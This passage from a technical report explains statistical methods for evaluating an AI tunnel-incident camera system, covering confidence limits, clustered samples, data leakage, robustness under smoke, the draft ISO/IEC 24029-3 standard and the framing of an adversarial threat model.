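| Bayesian, uniform prior | 2.95% | 2.59% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2.98% | 2.60% |

With 2,000 clips, the choice of confidence interval method hardly matters. With 99 clips that all pass, the normal approximation wrongly implies that the system can never fail. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test data, has the same defect because resampling 99 passes can only produce more passes. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues describe bootstrapping as the most common approach in machine learning. Clopper-Pearson is a sensible default for a safety claim because its excess caution makes the claim harder for the provider to support without adding to the risk for people in the tunnel.

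Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose a similar decision rule for the AI Act. A public authority would set the acceptable failure probability, and a system would be certified only if a statistical upper bound on its failure probability did not exceed that level. One of their tools relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any score between 0 and 1 but gives a wider margin than the binomial when failures are rare. For the tunnel's 2,000 clips, Hoeffding's inequality would add 2.7 percentage points to the observed failure rate, giving an upper bound of 4.7%. When a system fails the test, an assessor should check whether the cause is the system's performance or the formula's wider margin.

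### Clips from the same camera

The 2.6% limit assumes that the clips are independent. Suppose they come from 40 cameras, with 50 clips from each. Clips from one camera share its angle, lens and lighting, so a system that misses one of them is more likely to miss others. The intraclass correlation measures how similar the system's results are on clips from the same camera. It is 0 if those results are no more alike than results on clips from different cameras, and 1 if the system either succeeds on all of a camera's clips or fails on all of them.

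A correlation of 0.05 sounds negligible. With an average miss rate of 2%, however, it means that the cameras' own miss rates have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Most cameras would miss almost nothing, while one or two might miss an incident in ten. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of the result:

Design effect = 1 + (50 − 1) × 0.05 = 3.45

Effective sample = 2,000 ÷ 3.45 ≈ 580 clips

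The US health statistics office, NCHS, defines the effective sample size in the same way for its surveys. The reliability rules in its *Health, United States* use a version of the Clopper-Pearson interval that Korn and Graubard adapted for survey data. In the tunnel, 2% of 580 clips is 11.6 misses, and the upper limit rises to about 3.2%. SAS's manual *The SURVEYFREQ Procedure* describes a further adjustment for degrees of freedom, which here depend on the number of cameras. This adjustment raises the limit to about 3.3%. Both limits are above 3%, so the system no longer passes, because the provider has less evidence than it thought and not because the system performs worse.

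Filming more incidents with the same 40 cameras would not bring the limit down to 3%. With this correlation, their clips can never be equivalent to more than 40 ÷ 0.05 = 800 independent clips, and a 2% miss rate in 800 clips gives a limit just above 3%. Using more cameras could bring the limit below 3%. If the 2,000 clips came from 100 cameras, 20 from each, the design effect would be 1.95 and the limit about 2.9%.

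The effect varied widely between tests in Miller's measurements on language models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the correct standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Squaring that ratio gives a design effect of 9.3, so the questions were only as informative as about 1,030 independent ones. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, the ratio was 1.88, which implies a design effect of 3.5, almost the same as the tunnel's. On RACE-H, another reading test, the ratio was 1.10. A provider therefore has to estimate the correlation from its own data.

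Many evaluators seem to skip this step. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing (2026) found that typical evaluation pipelines for language models produce standard errors 40 to 60% too small. Ignoring the cameras would make the tunnel's standard error 46% too small. Software is no longer much of an obstacle, since *evalci* (2026) presents a free library that calculates clustered errors and describes every routine in it as decades old.

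The effective sample size is an approximation, and 40 cameras are not many. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations with small clustered samples, even clustered standard errors gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) uses mixed models to separate sources of variation in test results, and the tunnel provider could use one to estimate how much results differ between cameras. It should also consider whether to cluster by tunnel instead of by camera, because the evidence is even weaker if all 40 cameras hang in four tunnels with the same lighting.

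### Groups within the test set

An average can hide a group for which the system works badly. To keep the effects apart, treat the clips as independent again, and suppose the 40 misses divide like this:

| Incident | Clips | Misses | Miss rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 1,800 | 28 | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Person on foot | 200 | 12 | 6.0% | 9.5% |
| All | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% | 2.6% |

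The system passes overall, but it misses people almost four times as often as vehicles, so its overall miss rate depends on the share of incidents that involve people. In a tunnel where people made up 40% of incidents, the same system would miss 3.3% of incidents and exceed the threshold.

Annex IV of the Act requires the technical documentation to give the system's accuracy for specific persons or groups. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that testing combinations of characteristics, such as gender with ethnicity and age, requires either a very large dataset or an imperfect division of it. In the tunnel, if the system missed none of 60 clips of motorcyclists at night, the upper limit on its miss rate for that group would still be 4.9%. The documentation should then state that the evidence for this group is insufficient, rather than report a miss rate of zero.

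The provider can collect extra cases from rare groups and then weight the results to match how often those groups really occur. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays et al., 2026) uses such weights to test AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps). Its guarantee holds only if the tester knows how the sampled frequencies differ from the real ones. A tunnel provider that guesses how often people leave their cars cannot rely on that guarantee.

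Testing many groups also creates a multiple-comparisons problem, and its effect depends on the rule for passing. If every group must pass, testing more groups does not make an unsafe system more likely to pass, because a group that exceeds the limit still has at most a 5% chance of passing. But a good system becomes more likely to fail by chance. If the provider may instead select only the groups that passed, the chance of at least one false pass grows with the number of groups. A simple remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of comparisons. With ten groups, each limit then needs 99.5% confidence, and claiming a failure rate below 3% takes 174 tests without a failure per group instead of 99.

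### Errors in the labels

A test also needs a correct answer for every clip, and the people or programs that supply those answers make mistakes. The tunnel system has 15 seconds from the start of an incident to close the lane, so the labels must record when each incident began. If an automatic labelling program records the start too late, the test will count some late closures as successes.

*Noisy but Valid* deals with this problem for automated judges of language models. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) measures a judge's mistakes on a sample with known correct labels and then adjusts the pass mark. The adjustment depends on the true positive rate, which is the share of real failures that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate, which is the share of successes that it wrongly marks as failures:

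Observed failure rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

If the labelling program detects 80% of the tunnel system's misses and never reports a false one, the provider has to divide the 2.6% limit by 0.8. The result is about 3.2%, which is a fail. In practice the limit would be higher still, because the 80% is also an estimate.

High agreement with human labels is not enough when failures are rare. In *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* (2025), an automated judge agreed with people on 186 of 200 items, or 93%. A 7% rate of wrong labels would be more than twice the tunnel's 3% allowance. Checking only part of the sample by hand reduces the labeling work but can require more test sessions. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, a method that combined an automatic judge with human-quality checks needed 896 correct labels on average, compared with 3,045 without the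 judge, but it had to run 8,943 test sessions instead of 3,045.

The most serious labelling error is leaving incidents out of the test set, which no check of the set itself can reveal. If the provider finds its clips by searching the alarm log of an earlier version of the system, incidents that raised no alarm never enter the test, and the new version probably misses many of the same ones. If 30 incidents that the new version would miss were absent, the true count would be 70 misses in 2,030, or 3.4%. The provider needs a source of incidents independent of its own software, such as police reports, breakdown calls or the road radar.

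### Leakage from training data

Leakage occurs when a model does better in a test because it has information it would not have in real use. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 reviews from 17 scientific fields that had found leakage, affecting 294 papers. By May 2024, their running list, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had grown to 41 reviews from 30 fields, affecting 648 papers. In a later essay, *Scientists should use AI as a tool, not an oracle*, they write that the total is probably a vast underestimate.

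These counts do not measure how often commercial providers make the same mistakes, because the survey covers scientific papers and is not a systematic sample of them. Still, the errors appeared in published research, and the tunnel provider's work may have no outside reader before the sale. Such errors can also overturn a conclusion. Kapoor and Narayanan re-examined papers claiming that complex machine-learning models predict civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. When they corrected the leakage, the advantage disappeared.

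They distinguish eight types of leakage. Some are basic, such as having no separate test set, or using the test data when preparing the training data or choosing the model's input variables. Others could easily occur in the tunnel project:

- **Duplicates.** The same clip is in both sets, perhaps under two file names.
- **Related cases.** One broken-down lorry produces ten clips, and the provider puts seven in training and three in the test. Kapoor and Narayanan give the example of a study of tissue images that used the same patients for both.
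- **Illegitimate inputs.** An old alarm system printed a red border on the video after operators confirmed an incident, and the model learns to detect the border.
- **Time.** The provider trains on clips from 2027 and tests on clips from 2026, so the model has already seen later roadworks and vehicle types.
- **Selection.** The provider discards clips on which its labellers disagreed, which are probably the hardest ones. A study of autism prediction similarly left out borderline cases.

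Suppose 500 of the 2,000 clips are close copies of training clips and the system gets all of them right. All 40 misses are then among the other 1,500 clips. The miss rate on new material is 2.7%, with an upper limit of about 3.5%, so the system could have passed only because of leakage.

The usual protection is to split the data by source before doing anything else. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues discuss splitting medical images by patient, which gives a better estimate of performance on new patients but makes it harder to balance the two sets by image type. The tunnel provider should split by camera, or by tunnel if it intends to sell to tunnels that supplied no training data. It can also freeze the model and test it only on incidents recorded afterwards. The test clips then can't have been copied directly into the training data, although a stray red border could still reveal the correct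 answer.

### Using the test set more than once

A clean test set loses value each time the developers act on its results. If they keep the changes that happen to improve the score on these 2,000 clips, the final version will fit the clips' peculiarities, even if no test clip enters the training data. *Bridging Discovery and Treatment*, a 2025 review of cancer biomarkers, treats tuning a model on test-set performance as a form of leakage and lists it among the causes of overoptimistic accuracy figures.

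Suppose the provider tries 20 versions, each with a true miss rate of exactly 3%, and submits the best. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. Similar versions tend to miss the same clips, so the real chance would be lower, but it could still be far above the nominal 5%. The file should therefore state how many times anyone ran the test and what changed between runs. A developer who needs frequent feedback should use a separate validation set and save the test set for the final version. An assessor can enforce this by keeping the test set sealed.

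Collecting new clips after a failed test does not completely solve the problem, because a second attempt gives the system another chance to pass by luck. A provider that wants the option of a second attempt should plan for it and use 97.5% confidence both times. This makes each test harder to pass. With a 2% miss rate and 2,000 new clips from 100 cameras, the limit at 97.5% confidence is just above 3%, and the system fails again. With 200 cameras, the limit is about 2.9%.

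Some providers will prefer to test continuously and stop when the limit looks good enough. An ordinary Clopper-Pearson limit is invalid under that rule because it assumes a fixed sample size. Li and colleagues construct a limit that stays valid however often the tester checks it, using a betting game in which evidence accumulates with each case. Their limit applies to the probability of a new kind of failure, so it could not replace the tunnel's 3% test, but the same branch of statistics has methods for ordinary failure rates.

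### What the result covers

A sound held-out test sets an upper limit on the failure rate in the conditions it sampled. For the 40-camera tunnel system, the baseline result is an observed miss rate of 2.0% and an upper limit of about 3.2%. Because that limit is above 3%, the provider has not yet shown that the system meets its 3% claim, though it quite possibly does.

Measuring rare failures takes far more data than most providers can collect. Levy and Perl cite the aviation requirement that a critical function such as flight control fail no more than once in a billion hours of operation. By the zero-failure formula, showing this through testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. The tunnel's thresholds are modest, but 2,000 incidents may still not include a single lorry that has shed its load across both lanes.

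The Good-Turing method can estimate how much a test has left undiscovered. Originally a way of estimating the chance that the next animal seen belongs to a new species, it divides the number of types seen exactly once by the sample size. If six of the tunnel's 40 misses had causes that occurred only once, the chance that the next incident reveals a new cause of failure would be about 6 ÷ 2,000, or 0.3%. Li and colleagues use this idea to set an upper limit on that chance. They sorted the failures in records of AI coding agents into 538 types and needed an average of 3,045 sessions to bring the limit below 10%. A tunnel camera probably fails in fewer ways, but the limit covers only how likely a new type of failure is, and a rare one could still kill someone.

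The sampling assumption no longer holds when conditions change. Kapoor and Narayanan cite pneumonia models that did not carry over from one hospital's X-rays to another's because of subtle differences in how the hospitals produced the images. Replacing a tunnel's lamps or cameras could cause a similar problem, which a larger sample collected with the old equipment would not reveal.

Levy and Perl expressly exclude malicious attacks from their certificate because their method treats failures as random events, an assumption that attackers deliberately violate. A random sample of traffic will almost never include a lorry with a printed pattern that hides it from the neural network, but someone who has found such a pattern can use it every time. The system's 2.0% miss rate on ordinary vehicles then has no bearing on whether it detects that lorry.

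## Testing on shifted and corrupted data

The 2,000 clips in the held-out test show ordinary traffic in smoke-free air, so they don't support the provider's second claim, which is about smoke. To test that claim, the provider must either alter existing clips or collect new ones in conditions that the training data did not cover.

### Kinds of test data

Artificial corruption is the least expensive option. A program adds noise, blur, simulated fog or compression errors to existing clips. The original correct answers still apply, and the tester controls the exact size of the perturbation. But the result may not look realistic. Real smoke gathers under a tunnel's ceiling and glows near a fire, and a program that adds an even grey layer to the picture reproduces neither effect.

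Naturally shifted data consists of unaltered recordings from other sites or periods, such as a tunnel in another country, or the same tunnel after the owner replaced the lamps. These recordings are realistic, but somebody has to label them. Several conditions also usually change at once, so testers cannot tell from a worse score which change caused it.

Matched pairs show the same case twice with one condition changed. The provider could park a van in a closed tunnel, film it, fill the tunnel with theatrical smoke and film it again. If the system detects the van only in the first recording, the smoke almost certainly caused the miss.

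Metamorphic tests check whether the output responds correctly to a known change in the input. The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3 (ISO, 2025) gives examples from CheckList, a method for testing language software. If the tester swaps neighbouring letters to imitate typos, or adds a random web address to a social media post, the output should stay the same. If the tester adds a positive phrase to a text, the software's confidence that the text is positive should not fall by more than a set amount.

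For the tunnel, the provider could insert five seconds of empty road before an incident, and the lane should then close five seconds later. If the provider mirrors the picture, the closure should move to the opposite lane. These tests do not require knowing whether a clip contains an incident, so the provider can run them on thousands of hours of unlabelled video. However, because they do not check whether the output is correct, a system that never raises an alarm passes both. Metamorphic tests can therefore only supplement tests with correct answers.

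The false-report detector in AESIA's guide shows how much a test's result depends on the kind of change made to the data. The developers select equal numbers of true and false reports, replace 5% of the words in each (ten words in a 200-word report) at random from a broad list of Spanish words, and check how the system's answers change. Some of these replacements alter the correct answer. If people reread a sample and find that 4% of the altered reports now deserve a different answer, a system that changes its answer on 4% may have made no mistake. Misspellings and close synonyms would make a fairer test. The developers should also count changes from true to false separately from changes from false to true, because the guide treats classifying a true report as false as the especially serious error.

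### What image classifiers did on new photographs

Most of the evidence on how well test scores carry over to new data comes from image recognition. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two collections of labelled photographs, ImageNet and CIFAR-10. They used the same image sources and labelling instructions to match the originals as closely as they could. Models lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on the new ImageNet set and 3 to 15 on the new CIFAR-10 set. The best ImageNet model fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 images in the new ImageNet set, chance could account for about one point of that drop.

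Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and they could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images. The results did not fit another suspected cause, that developers had tuned their models against the old test sets for years. That should have made the newest models lose the most accuracy, but they tended to lose less than older ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. A confidence limit does not allow for this kind of difference between test sets. If an assessor rebuilt the tunnel test from the provider's own written procedure, a miss rate one percentage point higher would be unsurprising, and it would use up the whole margin between 2% and 3%.

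Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, examined whether artificial corruptions predict performance on natural shifts. They ran 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. More accurate models tend to do better everywhere, so they first subtracted that effect:

Effective robustness = accuracy on shifted data − accuracy expected there from a standard model with the same normal accuracy

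They then compared each model's effective robustness on corrupted images with its effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet set. The correlation was 0.24, so one explains only about 6% of the variation in the other. The correlation between resistance to deliberate attacks and effective robustness on the rebuilt set was −0.05. Training on larger and more varied data was the only measure that helped on several natural shifts, and at best it reduced the drop on the rebuilt set from 8.6 points to 7.5.

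The models date from 2020 or earlier, and the result concerns averages over many corruptions. Taori and colleagues say that a specific corruption may still predict a specific natural shift. So simulated smoke can be good evidence about real smoke if somebody has compared the two, but a high score on a general corruption benchmark is poor evidence that the system will work in a new tunnel.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, collected ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. Four of them give an idea of the range:

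| Task | What changes | Metric | Familiar data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue slides | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Animals in camera-trap photos | Camera | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Toxic online comments | Average versus worst demographic group | Accuracy | 92.2% | 56.0% |
| Code completion | Software project | Accuracy | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Of these datasets, the camera traps are most like the tunnel system, since both use fixed cameras that each cover one scene. The table should not be read as a forecast, because Koh and colleagues chose datasets that showed large drops and left out others that did not, including one on object recognition for self-driving cars in different places. They also tried three training methods designed for such shifts. All three helped on the toxic comments, but on the other datasets they brought little or no improvement over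 ordinary training and sometimes did harm, so a provider that has used such a method still has to test the result.

The size of a drop also depends on the baseline. Koh and colleagues give the example of software that finds heads of wheat in photographs, trained in Europe and tested in North America. If wheat grows more densely in the test region, the task is harder there, and even a model trained on local fields would score worse. Suppose the tunnel system misses 2% of incidents in the tunnels it was trained on and 6% in a new one. If a version trained partly on the new tunnel's footage still misses 5%, the unfamiliar surroundings account for only about one of the four extra percentage points. Engineers need this breakdown to know what to fix, but it should not affect the assessor's decision, because 6% is over the threshold whatever the cause.

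### Models that tie in testing

Models that look identical in ordinary testing can also behave differently on shifted data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained models several times on the same data, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made in training. The resulting models did equally well on held-out data but behaved differently on stress tests, which probe specific behaviour that an ordinary held-out test does not. This happened in every application they studied, including computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records.

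A training process is underspecified when the data does not determine which of several equally good rules the model learns. Suppose that nearly every stopped car in the tunnel's training clips has its hazard lights on. One training run may produce a model that relies on flashing lights, and another may produce one that detects stationary vehicles. Both miss 2% of stopped cars in testing. The first would probably do better in smoke but would miss a car with a dead battery.

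Underspecification differs from an ordinary flaw in the data, such as the one in a skin cancer model that D'Amour and colleagues cite. The model relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. Those marks did help to predict the label, so retraining on the same data would have reproduced the problem. With underspecification, retraining can create or remove a problem without changing the held-out score. A stress test therefore applies only to the exact version tested, and the tunnel provider has to repeat its smoke test after every retraining.

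### A sepsis model in other hospitals

In 2018 Epic Systems, a US maker of hospital records software, released a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83, where 0.5 is no better than chance. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the pooled result of outside tests at 0.65, and chance explains almost none of the variation between sites. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives the range as 0.47 to 0.83. In the best-known outside test, which *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* summarises, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its warnings were right.

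The second version of Epic's sepsis model did much better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems and found an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model at the same sites. Epic's own figures for the new version were 0.83 to 0.86, so this time the outside test broadly confirmed them. However, each site had first adjusted the model to its own past patients, and the study does not show how well it would have performed without that adjustment.

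The alert cut-off varied far more between sites than the AUROC did. To catch 60% of cases, one site needed to raise an alert at a score of 14 out of 100 and another at 37. If the first site had used the second's cut-off, it would have caught fewer than 60%. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate the model locally. The tunnel system has the same problem, because an alarm cut-off that suits one tunnel's lighting may be wrong for the next.

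The study also left out patients who developed sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the new model's scores at that stage. At the University of Michigan, this removed 30.1% of sepsis cases. Counting these cases as missed lowers the model's sensitivity there from 60% to 42%. The exclusion may be medically sensible, but an assessor has to know about it to interpret the 60% figure.

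### The draft standard ISO/IEC 24029-3

ISO/IEC 24029-3 would set out a procedure for tests like these. DIN's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* (2026) dates the circulated draft to February 2026, and ISS's *ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3* gives 28 April as the end of the enquiry. In June 2026 ISO still listed the standard as under development, with voting closed. Its catalogue showed related projects on the reliability, resilience and uncertainty of AI systems at earlier stages.

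The draft distinguishes two kinds of robustness. In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions within the intended domain, such as background noise for software that transcribes the German spoken in Germany. Out-of-domain robustness concerns inputs from outside that domain, such as Austrian German, and familiar inputs in unfamiliar proportions, such as 80% male speakers where the designers assumed half. In the tunnel, smoke that leaves 50 metres of visibility is in-domain and anything thicker is out-of-domain. The draft blurs this boundary by discussing distribution shift under the heading of in-domain robustness, so a provider should state its own boundary rather than rely on the labels.

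Before development, the provider specifies the perturbations and their intensity, and justifies a threshold for each. It then tests each perturbation separately where possible, along with meaningful combinations such as smoke with headlight glare. If the network later moves to hardware with less precise arithmetic, the provider should check that it still meets the thresholds. Once the system is in use, the provider regularly collects fresh data and applies the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher.

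The draft describes five families of measures:

| Family | What the tester measures | How the draft uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Performance drop | Difference in a metric between normal and altered conditions | Pass if the drop is below a threshold fixed beforehand |
| Targeted response | Share of tests in which the output responds wrongly to a known change | Pass if the share is below a threshold fixed beforehand |
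| Separability | Estimate of the smallest change that alters a decision | Comparing models only |
| Statistical reliability engineering | Probability that a perturbation causes a failure | Pass if it is below a critical probability fixed beforehand |
| Curvature | How complex the shape formed by the model's outputs is | Comparing models only |

The two families of methods for comparison, separability and curvature analysis, produce numbers with no obvious link to harm. One separability method estimates how fast the model's scores can change as the input changes. If "stopped car" scores 0.4 higher than "empty road", and that lead can shrink by at most 0.1 per unit of change in the picture, reversing the decision takes at least four units. But the 0.1 is estimated from samples, so the result is not a proof, and nobody can say how many units of change smoke from a fire would cause. Curvature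 analysis assumes that models with simpler output shapes are more robust. The draft therefore recommends against using either family as an absolute assessment.

As Tamponi and colleagues pointed out, the standard covers only neural networks. The draft also supports their doubts about general standards, because it gives no numerical thresholds or list of perturbations for any sector and leaves the provider to choose and justify both. It is still useful to an assessor, because it makes the provider write down choices the assessor would otherwise not see.

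Its clause on datasets is the most practical part. A tester may automatically alter an ordinary dataset, use a set of matched pairs, or use two separate datasets for normal and abnormal conditions. The two members of a pair should differ only in the condition under test. Separate datasets may also differ in size and origin, but that condition must be the main difference between them. In every case, the normal data must represent the intended use, and the provider must document how it selected, generated or altered the abnormal data.

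The same clause describes cross-validation and bootstrapping with retraining as examples of extra steps a tester may need. Cross-validation, according to the draft, gives only a rough estimate. In both methods, the tester trains the model repeatedly on different parts of the data and sees how much the results vary. This measures the stability of the training process but gives little evidence of whether the one model on sale works in smoke. The draft ends with two sentences on adversarial robustness, which suggest measuring the error rate under a fixed maximum perturbation and name some attack methods but set no threshold.

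### The smoke test

The tunnel provider now tests the system on 400 clips of incidents in smoke, and the system misses 18 of them, or 4.5%. In normal conditions it missed 40 of 2,000, or 2.0%. The miss rate is 2.5 percentage points higher in smoke, which is within the 3-point limit set in the claim.

Under the draft's rule for performance drops, the system passes, because the rule compares only the measured drop with the threshold. But both rates come from samples. If all the clips are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

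√(0.045 × 0.955 ÷ 400 + 0.020 × 0.980 ÷ 2,000) = 1.08 percentage points

The 95% interval for the rise therefore runs from about 0.4 to 4.6 points. The claim requires only a one-sided upper limit, which is 2.5 + 1.645 × 1.08, or about 4.3 points, so the provider has not shown that the rise is at most 3 points. A system with a true rise of 4 points would pass the draft's rule about one time in five, and one with a true rise of exactly 3 would pass about half the time. With these sample sizes, the system would have met the claim with 95% confidence only if it had missed no more than 13 smoke clips.

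Collecting more smoke clips seems the natural remedy, but it cannot work alone. Even with an unlimited number, the uncertainty in the normal miss rate would remain:

2.5 + 1.645 × √(0.020 × 0.980 ÷ 2,000) = 3.01 percentage points

If the estimated rise stays at 2.5, adding smoke clips will not bring the limit below 3 unless the provider also adds normal clips. With 4,000 normal clips, the provider would need about 9,900 smoke clips. Collecting them from a tunnel with ten smoke incidents a year would take about 990 years, so nearly all would have to be staged or simulated.

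The average can also hide the case that matters most. Suppose the 400 clips cover four densities of smoke, 100 clips each:

| Visibility | Misses | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200 metres | 2 | 2% |
| 150 metres | 3 | 3% |
| 100 metres | 4 | 4% |
| 50 metres | 9 | 9% |

The measured rise is 7 points in the thickest smoke. The claimed limit is 3 points in any smoke that leaves 50 metres of visibility, so the average of 4.5% is irrelevant. The draft is stricter here than its pass rule suggests, because it requires the tester to compare each part of the domain with its own threshold.

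### How matched pairs help

Suppose instead that the provider shows the system 400 incidents twice, once in clear air and once in smoke, with the same miss rates as before:

| | Detected in smoke | Missed in smoke |
|---|---|---|
| **Detected in clear air** | 381 | 11 |
| **Missed in clear air** | 1 | 7 |

The seven incidents that the system misses both times were simply hard, and they cancel out. Only the 12 pairs with different results carry information about smoke. The rise is (11 − 1) ÷ 400, again 2.5 points, and its standard error is:

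√(12 − 10² ÷ 400) ÷ 400 = 0.86 percentage points

That brings the one-sided limit down to 3.9 points. The saving is clearer in larger tests:

| Test | Total clips | One-sided 95% limit on the rise |
|---|---|---|
| 400 in smoke, 2,000 others in normal air | 2,400 | 4.3 points |
| 400 pairs | 800 | 3.9 points |
| 2,000 pairs | 4,000 | 3.1 points |
| 3,200 pairs | 6,400 | Just under 3 points |
| 6,800 in smoke, 6,800 others in normal air | 13,600 | Just under 3 points |

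Pairing halves the number of clips because the system tends to miss the same incidents in both conditions. If its misses in smoke were unrelated to its misses in clear air, pairing would save almost no clips. These limits use the normal approximation, which is good enough to compare designs, but the provider should use an exact method for the final claim because one cell contains only a single pair.

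Pairs also remove the baseline problem. Recordings of real fires may show more lorries, more panic and more people on foot than the normal clips, and any of these could raise the miss rate even without smoke, but they stay the same within a pair. Clips from the same camera are still related, because smoke may degrade one camera's view more than another's, and the provider has to allow for this in its calculation.

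The easiest way for the provider to make thousands of pairs is to add simulated smoke to its existing clips, but this again raises the question of whether the smoke is realistic. A sensible compromise is to film perhaps a hundred pairs with real smoke in closed tunnels, simulate the same smoke on the clear recordings, and check whether the system fails on the same pairs. If it detects the van in simulated smoke but misses it in real smoke, the large simulated test provides little evidence of robustness.

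### Estimating rare failures

Some failures are too rare for any of these samples. Statistical reliability engineering, the draft's fourth family, estimates their probability by simulation. One technique, multilevel splitting, approaches the failure in stages. Take one clip of a stopped car, and suppose that one random smoke pattern in a million would make the system miss it:

1. Generate 1,000 random smoke patterns and record how confident the system is that a car is there.
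2. Keep the 100 patterns with the lowest confidence. The highest confidence among them becomes the first level, which about one pattern in ten falls below.
3. Make small random changes to these 100 until there are 1,000 new patterns, all below the first level and in the proportions in which such patterns would naturally occur.
4. Repeat from step 2 until the confidence is so low that the system misses the car.

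If a tenth of the patterns survive each of six stages, the estimate is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and requires about 6,000 patterns. In the ideal case, the standard error is about 23% of the estimate. Plain random sampling would need about 18.5 million patterns to match that. Real runs need more than 6,000 because the new patterns resemble the old ones and the tester has to reject many of the new ones.

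The system passes if the estimated probability is below the critical one. The draft notes that such methods give no guarantee, unlike some formal proofs, but can explore a wide range of inputs and produce examples of failure. Engineers may find these examples more useful than the probability. An assessor should be careful with the probability, because it depends entirely on how the tester generates smoke. "One in a million" here means one in a million simulated patterns on a single clip, and does not estimate the probability of failure on the next car.

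The same family includes two measures of the model's uncertainty. Entropy is low when the model puts nearly all its confidence in one answer. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random parts of the network and checks whether the answer changes. The draft treats low values of both as signs of robustness, which is doubtful for a safety system because a model can be confident and wrong. For example, a model that reports an empty lane with 99% confidence has very low entropy even if the smoke is hiding a car.

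### Handing over to a person

A system need not give the right answer in every condition if it can detect conditions it cannot handle. The draft allows organisational measures as a way to achieve robustness. When a system relies on such measures, the tester may measure how reliably it detects the abnormal condition and hands control to an operator. AESIA likewise expects a system that can no longer work safely to interrupt its operation in a controlled way. For smoke beyond the 50-metre limit, this is the only realistic option for the cameras.

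The detector needs its own test, which measures both missed smoke and false warnings. Suppose it recognises 294 of 300 clips of very thick smoke. It misses 2%, with an upper limit of about 3.9%, and in those cases the control room sees an apparently empty road. If it gives a false warning 1% of the time, an operator has to watch the screens unnecessarily for about 88 hours a year and will probably start to ignore the warnings.

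Handover can also help within the intended domain. Suppose the system passes 40 of the 400 smoke clips to an operator, including 15 of the 18 it would have missed. The provider has to count the outcomes of those 40 clips too, because reporting only the 3 misses in the remaining 360, or 0.8%, would be misleading when the system has handed over its hardest cases. If the operator closes the lane within 15 seconds in 30 of the 40 cases, the total is 3 + 10 = 13 misses in 400, or 3.25%. The rise is then 1.25 points with a limit of 2.8, and the smoke claim passes, assuming that the system never hands over in normal conditions.

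That result depends on the operator as much as on the software. A test in which an engineer is waiting for the warning would overstate how well both perform, so the provider should run the test with control-room staff during an ordinary shift, when they have other tunnels to watch and do not know a warning is coming.

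## Testing by attack

Held-out clips and smoke tests estimate how often the tunnel system fails by chance. Evidence about attacks, such as a printed panel that hides a lorry from the cameras, has to come from people or programs that look for failures on purpose. This evidence mainly helps show compliance with Article 15(5), which covers deliberate interference.

Testers use two methods. In a search for adversarial examples, an algorithm alters inputs within an exact limit, such as how far each pixel may change, and records every alteration that makes the model fail. Another laboratory can reproduce the score from this search. A red team is a group of people or AI agents who look for any way to make the whole system fail, including ways nobody listed beforehand. It might discover that control-room staff dismiss alerts during shift changes, which altering pixels would not reveal, but a second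 team could work on the same system for just as long and find something else.

### The threat model

Both methods need a threat model. For the panel on the lorry, the provider could write:

| Part | Entry for the tunnel |
|---|---|
| Goal | The lorry stops and the system fails to close the lane within 15 seconds |
| Knowledge | The attacker has a complete copy of the neural network |
| Access | The attacker can drive through the tunnel but cannot touch the cameras, the network or the video |
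| Permitted change | One flat printed panel of up to 2 square metres on the back of the lorry, with no lamps |
| Effort | Six weeks of preparation and 20 trips |
| Conditions | Clear air, any lane, every camera position in the intended domain |

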